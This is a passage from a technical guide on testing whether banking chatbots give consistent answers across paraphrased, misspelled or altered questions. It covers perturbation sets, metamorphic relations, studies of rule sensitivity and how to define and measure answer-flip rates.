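Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models in 12 languages at error rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. The effect depended on the task. For the Qwen models, accuracy on mathematics problems fell from about 40% with clean text to about 27% at the 70% error rate, while performance on recognizing entailment barely fell at 10%. Larger models were less affected. At the 10% rate, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its score and the largest lost 3.7%. The effect also varied by language. At the same rate, results in English ranged from a 5.6% loss for Qwen to a slight gain for Gemma, while losses in Bengali ranged from 5.9% to 17.5%.

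Hu and colleagues found that accuracy was flat until about 12% of the words contained an error, then fell. On a set of arithmetic problems, it was 30 to 40 points lower when every word had an error. Concentrated errors were worse than scattered ones. Three edits in each of 20% of the words lowered accuracy about twice as much as a single edit in 50% of them, presumably because a word with one wrong letter is still recognizable. Replacing letters lowered accuracy more than doubling them or dropping a space. The researchers attribute this to tokenization, because accuracy fell as edits destroyed a larger share of the question's original tokens.

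In some languages, one typing error can make a whole word unintelligible. People usually type Japanese in Roman letters, which software converts into Japanese characters, so one wrong key can produce a meaningless string. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, tested 11 models on 384 multiple-choice questions at an error rate of 10%. Average accuracy was 60.9% on clean text. It fell by 4.7 points when they swapped keys and by 6.7 points when they substituted wrong ones. Replacing a word with another that sounds the same lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, and the other two types of error did not lower it. Each Korean syllable block takes several keystrokes, so errors fall inside the syllable. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that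 the accuracy of four models fell steadily as such errors increased.

Questions about law are closer to a bank's concerns, but there is little evidence on them. Lou and Shin put an error in every fourth, third or second word of 100 law-exam questions. Accuracy generally fell, and the ranking of the three models they tested changed, but more errors did not always mean a lower score. With so few questions, some of these changes are probably due to chance.

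For a bank that serves customers in English, light typing errors are unlikely to be the main problem. Our customer made two errors in 24 words, or about 8%, which is below the level at which Hu and colleagues saw accuracy fall. They also found that letting a model reason before answering recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to typing errors, but not the accuracy lost to spoken phrasing. Most of the models in these studies were small by current standards. However, the researchers tested models without a document search or filters, and a misspelled "debit" could still make a search return the wrong page.

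### Variants of the stolen-card question

The seed question is "A thief stole my debit card. I told you five business days after I found out. How much of the loss must I bear?" The table shows eleven attempts to vary it. Where an entry shows only part of the question, the rest is unchanged.

| Type of change | Variant | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | "A robber took my debit card. I notified you five business days after I learned of it. How much of the loss do I have to cover?" | Keep | The same rule and facts apply |
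| Structure and order | "How much of the loss must I bear if I told you five business days after I found out that a thief had stolen my debit card?" | Keep | Only the order differs |
| Casual register | "my debit card got stolen and i only told u 5 business days after i found out, how much am i on the hook for" | Keep | Every deciding fact is still there |
| Second-language phrasing | "Thief has stolen my debit card. I informed you five business days after I knew it. How much of the loss I must pay?" | Keep | The grammar is unusual but the meaning is clear |
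| Irrelevant detail | "A thief stole my debit card. My credit card is safe at home…" | Keep | The credit card has no bearing on the answer |
| Typing errors | "A theif stole my debit card… How much of the koss must I bear?" | Keep | Both errors fall outside the protected text |
| Looser timing | "I told you a week after I found out." | Keep | A week is still well past the two-day deadline |
| Added detail | "I told you five business days after I found out, because I was in hospital." | Reject | A hospital stay can extend the deadline |
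| Synonyms | "A thief stole my payment card." | Reject | It could be a credit card, which has a different limit |
| Structure | "I told you five business days after a thief stole my debit card." | Reject | It doesn't say when the customer found out |
| Typing errors | "I told you give business days after I found out." | Reject | The error has removed the number of days |

Exact number matching would probably get two of these wrong, rejecting "a week" and passing the variant that counts from the theft.

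### People, templates and language models as authors

People write the most varied and believable variants, and they leave things out as customers do. But they are slow and expensive, and a compliance officer asked to reword a query will tend to write tidy sentences. Front-line staff, who read customers' messages every day, may do better.

Templates and fixed rules give the most control. A template with one slot for the verb and another for the closing question can produce hundreds of variants without changing the deadline. In *PARSE*, Lacalamita (2026) drew on a published set of 189 rewrite rules, based on the grammar of varieties of English around the world, and added typing errors and dialect versions written by a language model. The rule-based rewrites barely changed three models' film recommendations and privacy ratings, while the typing errors and dialect versions changed them significantly.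 Rule-based variants are safe but may be too mild, so a bank that used only these could overestimate how stable its application is.

Most recent studies use language models to generate the variants because they are fast, cheap and fluent. Their output still needs filtering, and how much depends on the model. When Chataigner and colleagues asked for changes of preposition, GPT-4o produced 1.2 variants per passage, of which reviewers accepted 85%, while DeepSeek produced 3.3, of which they accepted 65%. DeepSeek therefore gave about two usable variants per passage and GPT-4o about one, but reviewers rejected about a third of DeepSeek's output.

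A model can also be trained to find equivalent wordings that cause another model to answer incorrectly. *Hallucination-R1*, one such paraphrase generator, was trained against one small model on simple factual questions, yet its paraphrases also caused errors in larger models and on other datasets. These variants are useful for finding weak spots, but a tester should keep them separate from ordinary ones because they would inflate any estimate of how often rewording a question changes the answer a customer gets.

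Query sets usually combine machine writing with human checking. For *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to write 200 opinion questions on technology, public policy, work culture and education, then five paraphrases of each. One of them reviewed all 1,000 paraphrases and corrected about 7%. They then put the questions to five models, which had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither" at temperature zero. For the most consistent model, DeepSeek Reasoner, about 91% of the answers to paraphrases matched the most common answer for their question. With five paraphrases per question, this leaves an average of 0.45 differing answers per question, so as many as 45% of the questions could have had at least one.

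Some of those dissents may have been reasonable. One seed question asked whether higher education should be free for students, and a paraphrase asked about "publicly funded college education for all citizens". A person could consistently support public funding for colleges that still charge fees. There was also only one reviewer, so agreement between reviewers could not be measured. The set is a useful model of the procedure, but a bank can apply a stricter test because its questions have correct answers that reviewers can compare.

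### Checking, removing duplicates and keeping records

Each variant then goes through the equivalence checks described in the previous section, and the checker itself is also worth testing. Priest had two language models look for changed facts in 36 rewrites of each of 40 complaints. Priest also gave them 100 texts with deliberately altered facts, and trusted a checker only if it caught at least 80% of these. Even so, one checker found a material change in 3.3% of the rewrites and the other in 11.7%. In a set of 1,000 variants, those rates would mean 33 or 117 flagged variants, so a bank that relies on one automatic checker should find out which kind it has. Testing it on a few dozen variants like the rejected ones in the table takes little effort.

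Near-duplicates waste effort and give one wording too much weight. Faghih and colleagues used a word-overlap filter with a cut-off of 0.8, which works for paraphrases but not for other types of change. The reordered variant in the table has an overlap of 0.96 with the seed question, and the misspelled one 0.92, so the filter would remove both, although each tests something the paraphrases don't. A tester should therefore apply the filter only to paraphrases. The tester should also compare the paraphrases with one another, since a language model asked for ten rewordings may return the same sentence twice with a different verb.

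The record for each variant should give its seed question, the type of change, the human author or exact model and version, the instructions given to the generator, any random seed, and the reviewer's verdict. Priest had two models rewrite every complaint and kept the rewrites in separate sets. The choice of rewriting model can affect how unstable an application appears. If a bank switches generators between two rounds of testing without recording which one produced each variant, it can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the application or the new variants.

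### Holding some questions back

Developers who see a failing variant can make the application handle that wording without fixing the underlying weakness, for instance by adding the customer's exact phrase to the search index. The next test then makes the application look better than it is. To avoid this, testers can keep part of the set secret from developers and use it sparingly.

The tester should split the set by seed question rather than by variant, so that all wordings of a question stay together. If developers have already seen five wordings of the stolen-card question, a sixth tests little that is new. Holding back an entire type of change, or all the variants from one generator, also helps show whether an improvement carries over to different kinds of wording.

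Priest took unusual care over this. After exploring the first 2,000 complaints, Priest drew 1,000 new ones and recorded a digital fingerprint of the sample, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the selection. The two models wrote the 72,000 rewrites only after this, and Priest ran the main analysis on them once. A bank that retests its application every few months can't be so strict, but it can replace a held-back question with a new one once developers have seen the application fail it.

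### How customers really write

A set made by rewording tidy questions can miss the way people write. A customer might type "card got stolen last wk what do i owe", which doesn't say what kind of card it was or when the customer discovered or reported the theft. Another might call a debit card "my Visa", which could equally mean a credit card. A generator instructed to preserve every fact won't produce messages like these from complete questions, because it will keep the details that these customers leave out.

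Research on people who go to court without a lawyer suggests that such gaps are common. Lou and Shin cite a survey of US federal judges and court clerks, who reported that these litigants left out material information and buried important facts in long narratives. They also cite Yang and colleagues (2025), who found that models given incomplete prompts filled in the missing facts and answered 41.1% of the time. In the stolen card example, a model that assumed, without saying so, that the customer had reported the theft promptly would answer "$50".

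The incomplete message is therefore a different question from the stolen-card one. A good reply would ask for the missing facts or give the limits for each case. The tester should add the message as a new seed question, with that reply as the expected answer, and then write variants of it.

Little published work compares synthetic variants with the questions that bank customers actually send. The nearest evidence comes from studies of simulated users, language models that play the customer in a conversation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 airline and retail tasks. Of the people's messages, 29% were short and 15.3% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% when GPT-4o played the customer. The simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once. The service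 agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and as many as 77.8% with simulated users, so a test built on simulated customers can overstate how well a system performs. The people were paid participants playing a role, and customers with their own money at stake may differ even more from simulated ones.

Two other studies support this. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between real users and 24 simulated ones in coding and writing tasks. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) drew on about 1,000 real chatbot conversations in 16 domains and found that simulated users struggled to reproduce some domain-specific behavior. This should concern banks, because their customers have their own habits and names for products.

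Asking a model to write more like a customer may not be enough. Zhou and colleagues gave one simulated user instructions based on their findings. Its messages became more like people's in some ways, but its overall score for realism fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Unlike most researchers, a bank has its customers' messages, so it can compare the variants with a sample of the log on message length, errors per word, the share of messages that name the product correctly, and the share that omit a deciding fact. If the log is full of eight-word messages and the variants average 25 words, the set needs more short ones. The same comparison is useful for typing errors, because MulTypo imitates a physical keyboard. People on phones make different mistakes, and autocorrect can replace a misspelled word with the wrong real one.

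## Metamorphic relations: testing without a known right answer

A perturbation set is easiest to use when every seed question has a stored answer, but often nobody has written one. A bank's chat log may hold a hundred thousand questions, while compliance staff may have time to answer only a few hundred. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any means of determining whether an output is correct.

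Metamorphic testing compares a program's outputs with one another, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. The method comes from Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, a technical report about ordinary software. Testers usually set aside tests that find no error, but Chen and colleagues used them to generate new tests. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a network. On a large network, it is hard to check that a route is the shortest. But if every link has the same length in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the program gives different distances for the two directions, the tester knows it has a fault without knowing the correct distance.

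### The definition

A metamorphic relation is a rule saying how the output should behave when a tester changes the input in a stated way. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ)), with *n* ≥ 2

Here *f* is the system under test. The tester starts with a source input, *x*₁, and usually alters it to make one or more follow-up inputs. The input relation *R*ᵢ describes how the inputs are connected, and the output relation *R*ₒ describes how the outputs must then be connected. A violation occurs when the input relation is true and the output relation is false. If the input relation is false, for instance because a supposed paraphrase changed the question, the tester should discard the result because it isn't evidence about the system.

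For our customer, *x*₁ and *x*₂ could be the two wordings of the stolen-card question. The input relation is that both have the same correct answer, and the output relation is that both replies state the same limit on liability. If the assistant replies "up to $500" to one and "no more than $50" to the other, at least one reply is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. If the replies agree, both may still be wrong.

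Cho and colleagues keep the task instructions fixed and alter only the text the model works on. A bank should likewise keep its instructions the same within each pair, or it won't know which change caused a difference in the outputs.

### Four kinds of relation

Write *c*(*f*(*x*)) for the limit on liability that the assistant states in reply to question *x*. An invariance relation requires the limit to stay the same when the tester only rewords the question:

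*x*′ is a meaning-preserving change of *x* ⇒ *c*(*f*(*x*′)) = *c*(*f*(*x*))

A must-change relation requires the answer to change because a deciding fact has changed. If the tester replaces "five business days" with "one business day", the customer has met the deadline, so the cap falls from $500 to $50:

*x* says five business days, *x*′ says one ⇒ *c*(*f*(*x*′)) < *c*(*f*(*x*))

A tester who knows only that the deadline falls between one and five days can require the two limits to differ without saying which is lower. Replacing "five" with "four" would not create a must-change relation, because both customers would have missed the deadline.

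An ordering relation fixes the direction of a change but not its size. Suppose a customer asks how much they can afford to borrow. With all else equal, a higher income must not lower the answer:

income in *x*′ ≥ income in *x* ⇒ *b*(*f*(*x*′)) ≥ *b*(*f*(*x*))

where *b* is the amount that the assistant states. This works even if the bank has never calculated the right amount for this customer. It fails for a subsidized loan with an upper income limit, so the tester must exclude such products. Ordering relations can also use three inputs. Where tax rates rise with income, each additional $10,000 of income must add at least as much tax as the previous $10,000 did, provided that no credit or deduction complicates the sum.

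Agreement between opposite questions is the fourth kind. Our customer might ask, "Is the bank allowed to charge me more because I had written my PIN on the card?" or "Is the bank forbidden to charge me more because I had written my PIN on the card?" Exactly one of the two answers must be yes:

*f*("Is it allowed?") = yes ⇔ *f*("Is it forbidden?") = no

A model that leans towards "yes" will tend to break this relation. But if the rule is conditional, "it depends" can be correct both times, so the tester has to compare the conditions.

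Little research tests pairs such as "allowed" and "forbidden" directly. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide the nearest evidence in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*. They asked ten open models which of two things was larger and which was smaller, naming the pair in both orders. The models' choices often contradicted the figures they gave when asked for each value separately. The smallest model in one family was almost twice as likely to answer correctly when the larger item came in the position the model favored. Larger models relied more on their own figures, and writing out the reasoning helped models of every size. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but a bank can copy the design by asking which of two accounts charges the higher fee and which the lower.

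### Half a million tests, and the false alarms

Cho and colleagues reviewed 1,024 papers, found 44 that defined metamorphic relations for language tasks, and extracted 191 relations from them. Most require equivalent outputs, and the next largest group requires different ones. Others require an opposite answer or an order between outputs, such as a more positive sentiment score after adding positive text.

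They ran 36 of the relations with their own tool, described further in *LLMORPH* (2025). In one example from that paper, a passage says that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question is which geological features glaciers form. GPT-4o correctly answered "unknown", because the passage doesn't say. When the tool added stray spaces to the text, the model answered "cirque". The tool could detect the fault by comparing the two answers, without being given the correct one.

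The main experiment used 1,000 items from each of four benchmarks. The tasks were answering questions from a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, scoring sentiment, and naming the relation between two things. The models were GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. Across about 561,000 tests, the outputs violated the relation 18% of the time. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14%, and Hermes 2 the highest, at 21%. The rate was 12% for answering questions and 32% for naming relations. It varied much more between the metamorphic relations themselves, from about 0% to 80%, as this selection shows:

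| Change to the text | Required output | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Add an irrelevant sentence at the end | Same | 11% |
| Paraphrase | Same | 17% |
| Replace words with synonyms | Same | 19% |
| Add keyboard mistakes | Same | 21% |
| Replace words with antonyms | Different | 27% |
| Add a negation | Different | 27% |
| Remove keywords | Different | 39% |

The must-change relations in the table have the highest violation rates, but this does not prove that models are worse at noticing changes than at ignoring them, because an automatic edit may not change the correct answer. If the edit negates a sentence irrelevant to the question, for example, the model should repeat its answer, but the tool will record a violation when it does.

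The three researchers checked more than 900 violations by hand to see how common such false alarms were, and found that only 62% were real faults. If that share held for all the violations, the true failure rate would be about 11%, not 18%. This estimate is rough because the sample gave equal weight to every combination of model, task and relation. In the tool paper, Cho and colleagues put the share of false alarms between 0% and 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

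Faulty edits were the most common cause of false alarms. One misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which few people could answer. Other false alarms came from comparing outputs. For free text, the tool converts both answers into embeddings and treats them as equivalent if their similarity is above 0.8, or as different if it is below 0.4. This method often failed to match "unknown" with other phrases that mean the same thing. It also treated "son" and "successor" as conflicting descriptions of Charles II's relationship to Charles I, although both are correct. The task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another did not have this problem, because the model had to choose from three fixed labels.

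This is another reason for a bank to compare only the limit and conditions stated in each reply. Comparing embeddings could also miss real faults, because "You may owe up to $50" and "You may owe up to $500" might score as nearly identical.

Cho and colleagues also reran about 99,000 failed tests to see how many of the failures were due to random variation between runs. Over ten runs, including the first, 28% of the tests failed every time and 62% failed at least six times. The other 38% failed five times or fewer, so a single failure is weak evidence of a fault. But rerunning a test does not show whether the fault is in the model or the test. Among the false alarms caused by faulty edits, 46% failed in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults. If an edit has changed the meaning of the question, a good model will keep giving a different answer, and the test will keep failing.

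### What newer studies add

These models are old. The GPT-4 version dates from November 2023, so its 14% is weak evidence about a current system. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest newer source. It surveys 93 studies and was co-written by T. Y. Chen, who introduced the method in 1998. One study in the survey found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are also out of date now, still changed yes/no answers after subtle edits in over 30% of cases in some settings.

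The survey is more useful for its account of what testers have begun to compare. Some studies test the document search by checking whether a question's embedding lies closer to a passage with the same meaning than to one with similar words but a different meaning. Others test whole conversations. For systems that take actions, a tester can compare the final state, such as whether the bank has blocked the right card, and ignore differences in the text. Developers of tax software have derived relations from tax law and applied them across several taxpayers, much like the three-income example above.

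Zheng and colleagues also describe attempts to have language models propose the relations. This saves work, and the models have found valid relations that human testers overlooked, but they also produce plausible relations that are wrong. A relation can miss faults if it is too weak or raise false alarms if it is too strong. A compliance expert should therefore approve each relation before a bank uses it, as they would an expected answer. The survey recommends running each test repeatedly and checking violations for statistical significance.

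### Changing the rule instead of the question

Many compliance tools put a rule and a set of facts into the prompt and ask whether the facts comply. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, tested whether the rule made any difference. They kept the facts the same and either deleted the rule, replaced it with a common rule from an unrelated field, or negated its obligations, turning "must" into "must not".

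The researchers used up to 200 cases from each of 20 domains, including data protection, website policies and four areas of finance: cryptocurrency, money laundering, cross-border payments and electronic money. Four of the five models were general-purpose: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The fifth, Llama Guard 3 8B, is a safety filter that the researchers adapted to read a rule.

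Across all five models, deleting the rule changed only 5.3% of the verdicts, negating it 7.0%, and swapping it 8.2%. For the general-purpose models, about half would have changed if the verdicts before and after the edit had been unrelated. Those models were right in 90–92% of cases with the real rule and 88–92% with no rule, so a bank that looked only at accuracy could not have told whether they were using the rule.

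Sadhu and colleagues qualify this result. Many of the cases were easy because the facts alone were enough to determine the answer. If a company sold customers' medical records without asking them, a model hardly needs to read the rule. So the researchers picked out the cases that a model got right with the rule and wrong without it. Each general-purpose model had only 94 to 187 such cases, or 2–5% of the total. On these cases, swapping the rule changed 73–78% of the general-purpose models' verdicts. The researchers conclude that models follow the rule closely when it decides the outcome.

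That conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence. The study selected cases in which removing the rule had already changed the verdict, so it is not surprising that replacing the rule changed many verdicts too. The study estimates that chance alone would change 67–72% of the verdicts in these cases, and only one of the four models clearly exceeded that rate after correction for the number of tests. Negating the rule changed only 33–52% of the verdicts, no more than chance would. The results suggest that the facts were enough to decide most cases, and that the study has too few of the others to show how well the models applied the rule.

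The edits are also imperfect must-change relations. Deleting a rule doesn't make a compliant company non-compliant, and an unrelated rule may not apply to the facts. Negation comes closest, because someone who did what a rule required has broken the opposite rule, but it applied only to rules containing "must" or "shall". The standard prompt also cut each rule off after 300 characters, which may have removed the relevant part. The researchers note that a changed verdict isn't necessarily legally correct.

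In each of the four general-purpose models, they also found a direction in the internal calculations that separated compliant cases from non-compliant ones, and measured how far a case moved along it when they altered the rule. The shift was 13–23% of the usual distance, which suggests that the rule had a limited effect on that measure, although the models may have represented the rule elsewhere. Asking the models to quote the relevant clause before giving a verdict did not significantly improve accuracy on the cases where the rule had made no difference, and it lowered Qwen's accuracy by 2.8 points. Pushing the internal calculations towards one verdict or the other did not help either.

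The results depended on the material. When the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B compare statements with contract excerpts, the same three edits changed 32% of its verdicts, and the model was right 79% of the time. On a set of legal questions, the edits changed 26% of its verdicts, but the model did no better than guessing. The other models tested were all small, and none of the models is recent. A bank should therefore run the test on its own rules and applications.

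For the stolen card, the bank can replace "$500" with "$700" in a copy of the passage on Regulation E and ask the question again. If the application follows its documents, the answer will change to "up to $700". If the answer is still "$500", the application will also be slow to reflect a real change in the law. Deleting the passage would be a weaker test, because the model may have learned the $500 limit in training. The bank needs access to the passages that the search returns, but nobody has to write a new legal answer.

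### A changed answer about risk

Investment advice is harder to test, because the output should change but nobody can say exactly by how much. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used 800 households from a US survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. People chose from four answers, ranging from no risk to substantial risk, and 41% of the survey's respondents chose a different one the second time. The researchers gave seven current models each household's age, education, income and wealth, with one of its two answers, and asked what share of its savings should be in stocks. Prompts for the same household differed only in the answer about risk.

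Changing it moved the recommended share by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model. For households whose answer had changed, the movement was 24 to 35 points. Submitting the same prompt twice moved the share by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so repeat-run noise explains little of the difference. The effect was about twice as large for people under 40 as for people 60 and over. The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews, but the movement was still 11 to 18 points in a separate group of people questioned six months apart with no crisis in between.

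An ordering relation is reasonable here because, all else equal, a greater willingness to take risks should not lower the share in stocks. An invariance relation would be wrong, since a client who wants less risk should receive different advice. The models satisfied the ordering relation on average when the researchers tried every answer on a scale from 0 to 10. But the relation holds whether the share moves by one point or fifty, so it could not show whether the movement was too large, which Bakshi and colleagues wanted to know.

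Their reasoning starts from the fact that the same person often answers the question differently for no financial reason. Suppose each answer is the client's true attitude plus some noise. Let *ρ* be the share of the variation in answers that comes from true attitudes, and *R*² the share that age, wealth and the other facts already predict. When the answer moves by one level, the best estimate of the true attitude moves by

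λ = (*ρ* − *R*²) / (1 − *R*²)

In the survey, *ρ* was 0.47 and *R*² was 0.21, so λ is about 0.33. A model that would move its advice by 27 points for a real one-level change in attitude should therefore move it by only about 9 points when the stated answer changes by one level.

To estimate how each model would respond to a real change, the researchers told it that answers to the question were very reliable. Five of the seven models gave the answer almost the same weight whether or not they were told this, and the two Claude models gave it somewhat less weight when they were not told. By these estimates, the advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as it should have.

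That multiple depends on several assumptions, most importantly the reliability of the answers, *ρ*. If some people really did change their minds during the crisis, *ρ* is higher than 0.47. At 0.8, which is higher than the researchers have seen in any retest of a single question of this kind, six models still moved 1.3 to 1.5 times as far as they should have, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 was within the margin of error. The movement of 10 to 16 points was measured directly, but the claim that it is excessive rests on a model of how people answer questions. The calculation also takes as given each model's own view of how attitude should affect a portfolio, so it can't show that any of the advice was right.

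An investment firm can still build a test from this by adding a ceiling to the ordering relation:

0 ≤ *s*(*f*(*x*′)) − *s*(*f*(*x*)) ≤ *k*

Here *s* is the recommended share in stocks, *x*′ states a willingness to take risk one level higher than *x*, and *k* is the largest change in *s* that the firm considers justified. The firm's advisers have to choose *k*, and should do so before they see the results. A low *k* could rule out appropriate changes, because a client who has truly decided to take no more risk is entitled to advice that reflects that decision. The application could also ask the client which answer they meant. In a scripted test, this removed nearly all of the unwanted change.

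### Consistently wrong answers

The main objection to testing without right answers is that a system can be consistently wrong. An assistant that told every customer "You can lose no more than $50" would satisfy every invariance relation for the stolen-card question, however the bank worded it.

In practice, outputs can satisfy a metamorphic relation even when the source answer is wrong. Cho and colleagues had correct answers for their source inputs, so they could count the errors that their relations missed. In about 27% of all tests, the source answer was wrong but the outputs still satisfied the relation. In only about 10%, the source answer was wrong and the outputs violated the relation. The figures are clearest for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, because comparing outputs caused no false alarms there. On that task, the relations missed about four out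 of five wrong source answers. About 11% of all tests violated the relation even though the source answer was right, and some of these revealed faults that checking the source answer alone would have missed.

The safety filter in *Verdict Without the Rule* is an extreme example. It answered "compliant" to almost everything, so altering the rule changed only 1.3% of its verdicts, the lowest rate of the five models, but it was right 51% of the time.

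Must-change relations catch this kind of failure. An assistant that always says "$50" fails when the tester changes one business day to five and requires a higher limit. But these relations miss an assistant that doubles every limit, saying "$100" for one business day and "$1,000" for five. It gives the same answer to every paraphrase and a higher limit when the customer misses the deadline. More generally, if *f*\* gives the correct limits and *g* is any strictly increasing function, an assistant that states *g*(*f*\*(*x*)) satisfies every invariance, must-change and ordering relation that the correct limits satisfy, provided the relation compares only the limits. Likewise, an assistant passes the test of opposite questions if it wrongly says that the bank is allowed to charge customers more for writing down their PIN, and also says that the bank is not forbidden to do so.

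Only comparing the model's answers with the rule will reveal such errors, so a bank also needs a subset of questions with known answers. This subset can be fairly small, because the same answer applies to every meaning-preserving variant of a seed question. If experts answer 100 seed questions and each has 20 variants, the bank can check 2,000 replies for correctness as well as consistency.

Cho and colleagues suggest using violations to decide which inputs an expert should review. This is an efficient way to find the cause of a known inconsistency, but it would never select the question that the assistant always answers with "$50". The bank should therefore draw part of the subset at random from the questions that passed every test.

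## Defining and measuring an answer flip

To turn replies into a flip rate, a tester has to decide what counts as a different answer and how to count the differences. The same set of replies can have a flip rate of 3.6% or 10%, depending on the definition.

### What counts as a different answer

Labels are the easiest outputs to compare. If an application sorts complaints into "refund", "apology" and "no action", two replies count as different when their labels differ. A refusal needs its own label. If an assistant replies "up to $500" to one wording and "please call us" to another, only one of the two customers learns the limit, even though the replies don't contradict each other. In their text classification study *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) add a label for outputs that match no valid class.

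Faghih and colleagues grade factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. This grading misses some flips. If "$50" and "$5,000" are both incorrect, a change from one to the other does not affect the grade. For mathematics problems, the researchers also counted each distinct wrong number as a separate answer, which revealed instability that the simpler grading had missed.

Numbers need a common form before anyone compares them. "5%" and "0.05" can be the same rate, while a rise of 5% and a rise of 5 percentage points are different claims. After converting the units, the tester can call two numbers *a* and *b* different if

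|*a* − *b*| / max(|*a*|, |*b*|) > *t*

where *t* is the tolerance. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, a study of repeated runs on financial tasks, use a tolerance of 5%, which they base on the accounting idea of materiality. They note that SEC-QA, a benchmark on company filings, allows 1%. Their own example of a material error is $1.05 million in place of $1.00 million, which is 5% of the smaller figure but only 4.8% of the larger. The formula above would let it pass, so the choice of denominator matters too.

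A tolerance suits an analyst's estimate better than a legal limit. An answer of $490 misstates Regulation E's $500 limit, even though it is within 5%. Close figures can also fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Cash deposits of $9,950 and $10,050 differ by about 1%, but the bank must generally report only the second. A tolerance also doesn't divide answers into clear groups. At 5%, 100 matches 104 and 104 matches 108, but 100 doesn't match 108, so the tester has to compare every pair directly.

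For free text, the tester must first extract the decisive claim. For the stolen-card question, this means recording the amount, whether it is a ceiling or a sum the customer definitely owes, and the condition attached to it. Here is how some replies compare with "You may owe up to $500, depending on when the thief used the card":

| Reply | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Your share is capped at $500. The exact sum depends on the dates of the withdrawals." | Same | Same ceiling and condition |
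| "The $50 limit no longer applies, so you may owe up to $500, depending on when the thief used the card." | Same | The reply mentions $50 only to rule it out |
| "You could owe up to $500." | Omission | The condition is missing |
| "You owe $500." | Flip | A ceiling has become a debt |
| "You can lose no more than $50." | Flip | Different ceiling |

Before seeing any results, the bank should decide whether omitting a condition counts as a flip. There is a good case for counting it, because the condition is part of the correct answer. There is also a good case for reporting such omissions separately. Whoever extracts the claims should read one reply at a time, without seeing which wording produced it.

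### The right answer in a broken format

Many applications pass the model's output to another program, which needs it in a fixed format. Rewording the instructions can break that format without changing the answer. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) measured format errors and answer changes separately. They had eight small open models sort 4,000 news items into four categories and return the result as JSON, a machine-readable format, with three required fields. They worded the instructions in four ways and ran each version three times.

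For most of the models, the category rarely changed. With each rewording, Qwen2.5 7B gave the same category as it had under the original instructions for 94–95% of the items. But with two of the three rewordings, the original and reworded outputs both contained readable JSON for only about 30% of the items, compared with 98% for the third. In one case the model correctly chose "Sports" but left the brackets off a list, which made the whole record unreadable. Mistral 7B kept both its categories and its format, so the problem depends on the model as well as the wording.

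Counting every unreadable output as a different answer overstates the number of flips. This may have happened with Olmo 3 7B, whose categories agreed for only 20–35% of the items. Three runs of its original instructions agreed on 34% of the items, close to the 35% for which all three runs contained readable JSON. The scoring program probably found no category in many of the outputs and counted each missing category as a disagreement.

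The opposite mistake is to count two broken outputs as a match. Maiti and Chowdhury's measure of "execution agreement" seems to do this, since it is about 70% for Mistral even though only 43% of that model's original outputs met every requirement. A bank should therefore record separately what each reply claims and whether its format is valid. A badly formatted reply can still stop a refund, but it needs a different fix from a reply that gives the wrong limit.

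### Four ways to count

Let *n* be the number of wordings of a question, including the seed, and *n*ₐ the number that get answer *a*. The pairwise flip rate for the question is the share of pairs of wordings whose answers differ:

*D* = 1 − Σₐ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

The average of *D* over all questions estimates how often two customers who ask the same thing in different words will get different answers.

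The any-flip rate ignores how the answers divide:

any-flip rate = questions with at least two different answers / all questions

Neither rate requires a correct answer. If the bank has one, it can also count flips in each direction:

right-to-wrong rate = wrong answers to variants / all variants, for questions where the seed got the right answer

wrong-to-right rate = right answers to variants / all variants, for questions where the seed got a wrong answer

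The strictest measure gives credit for a question only if every wording gets the right answer:

all-wordings accuracy = questions with no wrong answers / all questions

Suppose a tester asks an assistant the stolen-card question in ten wordings. Eight get the answer "$500" and two get "$50". Ten wordings make 45 pairs, and 8 × 2 = 16 of those pairs differ, so the pairwise rate is 16/45, or 0.36. Faghih and colleagues use a different version, 1 − Σ*p*ₐ², where *p*ₐ is the share of wordings that get answer *a*. It gives 0.32 because it allows the same wording to be drawn twice.

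Suppose the full test has 100 questions, of which 10 split like this one and 90 get the same answer every time. The pairwise rate is 10 × 0.356 / 100, or 3.6%, and the any-flip rate is 10%. A second assistant that gave one answer different from the rest on each of 20 questions would have a similar pairwise rate, 4%, but an any-flip rate of 20%.

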